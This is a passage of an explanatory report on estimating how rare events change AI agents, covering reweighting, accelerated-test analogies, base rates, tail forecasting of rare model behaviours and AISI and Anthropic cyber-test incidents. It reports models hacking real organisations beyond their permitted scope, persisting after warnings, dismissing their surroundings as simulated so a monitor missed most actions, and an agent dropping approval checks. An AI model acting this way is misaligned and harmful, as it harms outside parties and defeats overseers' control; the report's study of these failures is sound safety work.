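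Developers sometimes want to keep the distortion, such as when they want an agent to handle rare crises well. Schaul and colleagues discarded 99% of the training images for five of the ten handwritten digits and left the test images balanced. Uncorrected prioritised replay performed almost as well as training that weighted the scarce digits a hundred times as heavily. But keeping the distortion is a mistake when a laboratory wants to forecast how natural experience will change the agent.

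Even the right weights correct only the average update to the agent, and the average outcome may still differ from that of natural runs. If an oversampled run contains three crises, each weighted at one-sixtieth, their updates add up to one-twentieth of a full-strength crisis update. At natural rates, most short runs contain no crisis, and nearly all the others contain one at full strength. Suppose a full-strength update has a 20% chance of changing the agent, while a very small one never does. Lasting change would then occur in about 1% of natural runs and in none of the corrected ones. The correction works well if the agent changes in proportion to each update, but badly if only a large update can change it.

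The laboratory could instead count each crisis once and each ordinary interaction sixty times. This would give the learner three crises and the equivalent of 180,000 ordinary interactions, as in deployment. But very large updates can disrupt a neural network, which is why Schaul and colleagues scale their weights so that they only shrink updates. The learner would also learn less from sixty repetitions of one invoice than from sixty different invoices.

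### Why a note can't be stored at one-sixtieth strength

None of this helps an agent that learns by writing notes, because a note is either in the file or not. The laboratory could keep each event's note with probability 1/60 and delete it otherwise. The average would be right, but most runs would keep none of these notes, recreating the shortage that led the laboratory to oversample.

The laboratory could also add a sentence to the note saying that the triggering events are rare. But this would change the text whose effect the laboratory is trying to measure, and there is little reason to expect the model to discount the note by the right amount, since agents overgeneralised even from full transcripts. Giving the note a lower score in searches makes it appear less often, but doesn't weaken it when it does appear, because the model still reads all of it.

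For these agents, testers have to correct for this in the design of the test. For example, they can let an agent build up a memory through ordinary work, then start several copies from that memory and give each copy a single event.

### Product tests that create their own failures

Engineers have faced a similar problem for decades. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) describes how manufacturers predict years of product life from short tests under heavier use, higher temperatures or other stress. In one example, a washing machine bearing has a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median falls to about ten months, assuming the faster pace doesn't change how many loads the bearing survives.

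That condition often fails. A toaster has to cool down between uses, or the accumulated heat will change how many uses it survives. The error can also go the other way, since some parts of copying machines last for more copies when the machine prints faster. Escobar and Meeker call this reciprocity breakdown. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list ignoring the effect of idle time as a common mistake in tests that raise the rate of use. The ordinary interactions missing from a compressed run are much like idle time, because they too may change the agent between one stress and the next.

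Severe tests can also produce failures that would never happen in normal use. Escobar and Meeker describe a manufacturer that made a costly effort to eliminate one such failure. In another case, engineers tested light-emitting diodes at several temperatures and currents to predict how long they would last. A new type of failure appeared at the most severe setting, and including those results gave physically impossible estimates of the diodes' life under normal conditions.

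Escobar and Meeker therefore separate tests that predict a product's lifetime from tests that look for weaknesses. When a product fails a test for weaknesses, engineers find the cause and ask whether the same failure could happen in use. A laboratory can do the same for an agent by reading its notes. If the office agent stops asking for approval after three crises and has written "this company is always in crisis, so act first", the unnaturally high frequency of crises in the test probably caused the failure. If it has written "the finance director prefers speed to checks", a single crisis could have had the same effect, and the laboratory can test this by giving another copy of the agent only one.

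When a product's life depends on how fast the test runs, engineers often predict its life in normal use by testing it at two or more speeds and fitting a power law. Suppose 40% of events change the office agent when there is one event per 1,000 interactions, and 30% do when there is one per 3,000. A power law fitted to these two points gives about 14% at the natural density of one per 60,000, but a curve that levels off at 28% would fit them equally well. If agents meet three events on average in six months, 34% of them would change in that time at the first rate and 57% at the second.

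Escobar and Meeker warn that test data usually provide little information about errors in the model close to normal conditions. They also quote the engineer R. A. Evans, who considered a tenfold acceleration reasonable but thought that much larger factors "tend to be figments of the imagination". The office agent's three-day run compresses its work 60-fold. A run at one event per 10,000 interactions would reduce the remaining gap to a factor of six. At that density, the power law predicts that about 22% of events would change the agent, while the other curve predicts at least 28%, so the laboratory would need several hundred such events to tell the two curves apart.

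## Unknown frequencies and events nobody listed

A third source of disagreement is whether anyone knows which events an agent will meet, and how often. Reweighting gives wrong results if the assumed rates are wrong, and injection leaves out any event that nobody has thought of. Replaying logs avoids both problems for events common enough to appear in them, but it misses the rarest ones.

### What a wrong base rate does to an estimate

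If independent events average $\lambda$ per deployment, and each has a chance $c$ of causing lasting value change, the chance of at least one such change is

$$P = 1 - e^{-c\lambda}$$

When $c\lambda$ is small, this is almost equal to $c\lambda$, so any percentage error in the base rate $\lambda$ causes nearly the same percentage error in the estimate. The table uses the hypothetical office agent's 20% chance of change per event.

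| True average number of events | True chance of lasting change | Estimate if the assumed rate is ten times too high | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.60% | 5.8% | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 45% | 7.7 |
| 3 | 45% | 99.8% | 2.2 |

The error looks smaller in the last row only because a probability can't exceed 1. If few deployments ever meet an event, a tenfold error in its rate makes the estimated risk wrong by a factor of ten too.

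Extra runs reduce sampling error but not uncertainty about how often the triggering event occurs in deployment. A laboratory whose uncertainty about that rate spans a factor of ten should report its estimate at both ends of the range, which requires no new runs.

### Counting events in logs

Logs from an earlier agent are the natural source of rates. The precision of an estimated rate depends on how many events the logs contain, not on the number of ordinary interactions. If a log of 600,000 interactions contains ten forged supplier emails, the 95% confidence interval for the expected count is about 4.8 to 18.4, or one per 125,000 interactions to one per 33,000. That is good enough for most purposes. With three emails, the interval is 0.6 to 8.8, and the upper end is 14 times the lower.

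Estimating the rate also requires finding the emails. Suppose a classifier catches all ten but wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 ordinary interactions. It then flags about 60 harmless messages as well, and unless a person reads the flags, the estimated rate is seven times too high. Missed events are worse because they are harder to notice. If the classifier catches only five of the ten, the other five lie among some 600,000 unflagged interactions, and a reviewer who reads 1,000 of these has less than a 1% chance of finding one and learning that the classifier misses events.

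Even an accurate count of past events may not predict their future rate. Fraudsters send more of whichever forged emails work, so the old rate partly reflects how the old agent responded. It can jump as soon as someone finds a wording that fools the new agent. That person will probably send it to many agents in the same week, which also breaks the assumption that events are independent. New products may have no relevant count at all. For example, if last year's agent couldn't make payments, its logs don't show how often people will try to trick this year's agent into making one.

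Reviewers can use logs to estimate roughly how much a list leaves out. Ecologists use the Good–Turing estimate to judge what share of the next animals they catch will belong to species they haven't seen. For triggering events, the estimate is the number of types that have occurred exactly once divided by the total number of events. If reviewers find 40 triggering events in a log, and six of them are each the only event of their type, about 6/40, or 15%, of future triggering events will be of a type that isn't in the log.

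For an office agent that meets three events in six months, this means 0.45 unlisted events. The six-month risk is 40% if those never change the agent, since only the other 2.55 events contribute, and 62% if they always do. This range is useful, but it depends on the future resembling the log and on reviewers having looked for anything odd, not just events they already had in mind.

### Forecasting from near misses

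Another approach is to measure how close ordinary inputs come to causing a failure, and to extrapolate from the closest. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method. It requires a definition of the failure and a representative sample of inputs, but no list of events that might cause the failure.

The method begins with the elicitation probability of each input, which is the chance that the model's reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that elicits the behaviour one time in 10,000 is much more worrying than one that does so one time in a trillion, but trying each prompt once would probably show no difference. Jones and colleagues mostly calculate the probability of one specific harmful reply from the model's output probabilities. Where many replies would count as harmful, they draw 100 or more replies to each prompt and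 count the harmful ones.

They then convert each probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which rises as $p$ rises. They rank the inputs and keep the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect a simple pattern among them. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of inputs that score above $\psi$, then for many distributions its logarithm is close to a straight line at the top end:

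$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten points and extend the line. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the score that one input in $n$ should exceed,

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

and they convert this score back into a probability.

For example, a laboratory might estimate, for each of 1,000 ordinary messages, the chance that the office agent responds by writing a standing rule against checking payments. Suppose one message in 100 has a chance of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a chance of at least $10^{-4}$. On a straight line, every tenfold increase in the number of messages shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a third (from 6 to 4). Even if the agent wrote no such rule during the test, the worst of 10,000 messages should then have a chance of about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.7%.

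In the main experiment, a language model wrote requests for harmful information about 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

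They also tried 100,000 system prompts that gave a model different jobs and personalities, and forecast how many would lead it to pick a misaligned answer, such as one that increases its own power. The typical error was a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 when they used the bell curve.

The simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the samples. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend further, but nobody has checked this against a deployment of billions of messages. They also assumed that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. They note that this may fail when adversaries adapt or users take a model into new settings, both of which also make logged rates unreliable.

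Machine time limits what a laboratory can forecast about a long-running agent. Drawing 100 replies to each of 1,000 messages, at thirty seconds each, takes about 35 machine-days, and 100 replies are too few to measure a probability much below 1%. Following every reply with 3,000 further interactions, to see whether a change lasts, would bring the total to about 100,000 machine-days. A more practical plan is to forecast how often the agent writes a dangerous note, then use branching to find out what such a note does.

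### Why these forecasts miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors come from. For the highest score in deployment, they show that

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} = T + C - G + \text{a remainder}$$

and for many distributions the remainder becomes negligible as the sample grows.

$T$ is noise from the ranking. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as if about 1 input in 1,000 exceeds it. The score's true rarity varies from sample to sample and, on the logarithmic scale of the fit, is greater on average. The fitted line therefore rises too fast, and the forecast tends to be too high. $C$ depends on whether the true curve bends. The forecast is too low if the highest scores climb faster than a straight line, and too high if they level off. $G$ arises when deployment contains a rare, high-risk kind of input that the sample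 lacks, and it always lowers the forecast.

A closely related paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes over-prediction as the typical case and the safer way to be wrong. That is reasonable as long as the sample contains every kind of input that matters. Suppose 1 in 20,000 messages to the office agent has a 50% chance of producing the standing rule. A sample of 1,000 messages has a 95% chance of containing none of these, and extrapolating the line from the earlier example then gives a chance of about 2.5% for the worst message in six months. The agent will receive about nine of the 50% messages in that time. This is under-coverage again, and it can't be detected from the ten highest scores.

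Real prompts seem to behave more like this than like the typical case. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and scored each by the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast was too low for every one. Jones and colleagues reported much better forecasts, but their requests all came from models following similar instructions. Real users' messages are more varied, so a small sample is more likely to lack some dangerous kind.

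Estimates are less accurate when test inputs differ from deployment inputs. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the sample from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment from the others, and the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that, in a large enough deployment, two distributions that are almost identical by standard measures can differ by any amount in their highest scores. A laboratory therefore can't show that its logs are close enough to next year's traffic by comparing typical messages.

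Their remedy is to fine-tune the model. They repeatedly split the training inputs into a small sample and a large mock deployment, and train the model to reduce the gap between the forecast from the sample and the result in the mock deployment. In the password game this cut the squared error about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked for this in a version of the game with a stricter system prompt and found no leaks.

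### Black-box models and invented populations

Outside testers usually can't see a model's internal probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only prompts and replies. It draws random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a small surrogate model to turn them into short prompts. It sends these to the model under test, scores the replies for severity, keeps the prompts that produced the worst tenth, generates variations on them, and repeats. Each completed round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1, much as in splitting.

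The failures in this study are replies that waste computing, either by running to 20,000 tokens or more or by repeating themselves endlessly. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 produced an overlong reply to about 1.3% of the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for about 0.03% at high effort, and estimating that rate took 3,700 queries.

The percentages refer to prompts that no customer would write, and Eshra and colleagues say these figures aren't estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Swapping one surrogate for another changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For Qwen3.8-27B, the probability of endless repetition was about 5% with one surrogate and 0.09% with another. A developer could still use a fixed surrogate to compare two memory designs, since both would face the same prompts, but the ranking might change with a different surrogate.

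### When the agent itself changes

All these methods assume that the model stays the same from the first input to the millionth. Schwarzer and Niekum treat the shape of the tail as a property of the model, which is why training can change it. An agent's notes can change it too. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, a single note made Claude Sonnet 4.6 far less safe, so a forecast based on the agent without the note would have been useless for the agent with it.

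Suppose the expected number of events in month $i$ is $r_i$, and the chance that an event changes the agent that month is $c_i$. The chance of lasting change over six months is then

$$P = 1 - \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{6} r_i c_i\right)$$

With an average of half an event a month and a steady 2% chance per event, this probability is 5.8%. If the 2% doubles every month as notes build up, it rises to 47%. A laboratory that measured only the first month would get 2% in both cases.

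It could instead save the agent every month and score the same fixed set of messages on copies of it. Jones and colleagues suggest something similar for live monitoring, tracking the highest elicitation probability to measure how close a model is to failing. If the top scores rise from one month to the next, the old line no longer applies. But this requires six months of realistic history, which a compressed run doesn't provide. The event rates $r_i$ may also change.

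### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. A longer study in September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth incident. Because nobody had set out to study rare events, these incidents are a good check on whether developers can list such events in advance.

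Each test asked a model to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. They said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In two of the incidents, the target machine became unreachable partway through. In one of these, the model tried eight times to give up, but the command to do so didn't work.

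The incidents consisted of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the Claude Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found and attacked a real company with nearly the same name. A test that stopped after 1,000 actions would have recorded nothing wrong.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents. This search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed only while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A filter flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

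These counts are hard to turn into a base rate. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but the scan included a lot of unrelated work by design. The first search found six of the runs among 141,000 transcripts, or one in 23,500. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, almost entirely because they use different definitions of an opportunity for the event to happen.

Automated monitors could also miscount incidents. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. With this written reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Counts that rely on such a monitor could therefore be too low when the model has written reasoning that justifies the harmful act.

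Anthropic's earlier tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Each of these conditions is easy to think of, but twenty such conditions can form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Running every set of three ten times, at ten hours a run, would take 4,750 machine-days and would still miss any condition outside the twenty. Anthropic is now adding impossible tasks, multi-agent settings and runs of thousands of turns to its tests.

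### Resampling from the transcripts

To find out what had caused the behaviour, Anthropic restarted models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing what the model had just seen. These reruns branched from a transcript instead of from a saved agent. When the reruns lasted several turns, another model simulated the results of any further actions.

An internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When restarted from the same moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If instead a few copies stop within ten actions and the rest never do, the figure would stay at 5.5% however long they ran. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. In either case, the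 original transcript, though reassuring, was a poor guide to what the model would usually do next.

Other edits showed which conditions affected the models' behavior. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its harmful plan, stronger evidence that the network was real raised the share of reruns in which it said so from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, and more evidence made no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which it engaged with the target from 69% to 23%. The internal research model gave up within four turns of losing its target in every rerun where the instructions offered a way to end an impossible task.

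Timing also mattered. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A laboratory that injects a warning and checks only the next action would greatly overestimate the warning's effect.

Reruns start with the harmful history already in place, so they partly measure whether a model continues it. How models rank can also depend on the starting transcript. Claude Opus 5 never took the next harmful step when started from Mythos 5's transcript, but almost always did when started from the internal research model's.

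Anthropic therefore also built simulated versions of the whole exercise and ran models through them from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour, so a fixed scenario would probably give lower rates. The models that did harm also said, correctly this time, that some or all of the situation was fake.

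Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in deployment, so the base-rate problem remains. Mythos 5 would do severe harm in about 1 in 1,200 long runs if the conditions arise in 1 in 1,000, and in about 1 in 12,000 if they arise in 1 in 10,000.

These were failures within a run, and nobody has shown that they were lasting changes in values. When asked at different points in its work whether its actions might affect real systems, Mythos 5 acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers early on and almost never by the time it did the most damage. The share rose to about 40% after the software condensed the transcript into a summary for the second time, which suggests that much of the change in its answers depended on the text the model could see.

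### The UK incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in the same month, although it had switched on internet access deliberately. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, and that the actions were more severe than staff had anticipated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

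*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) resumed the worst run from edited summaries of its history and simulated all further actions. Even after 16 edits indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 continued in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the resumed runs because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They then built 100 simulated scenarios around the same kind of failure and ran eight recent models through them.
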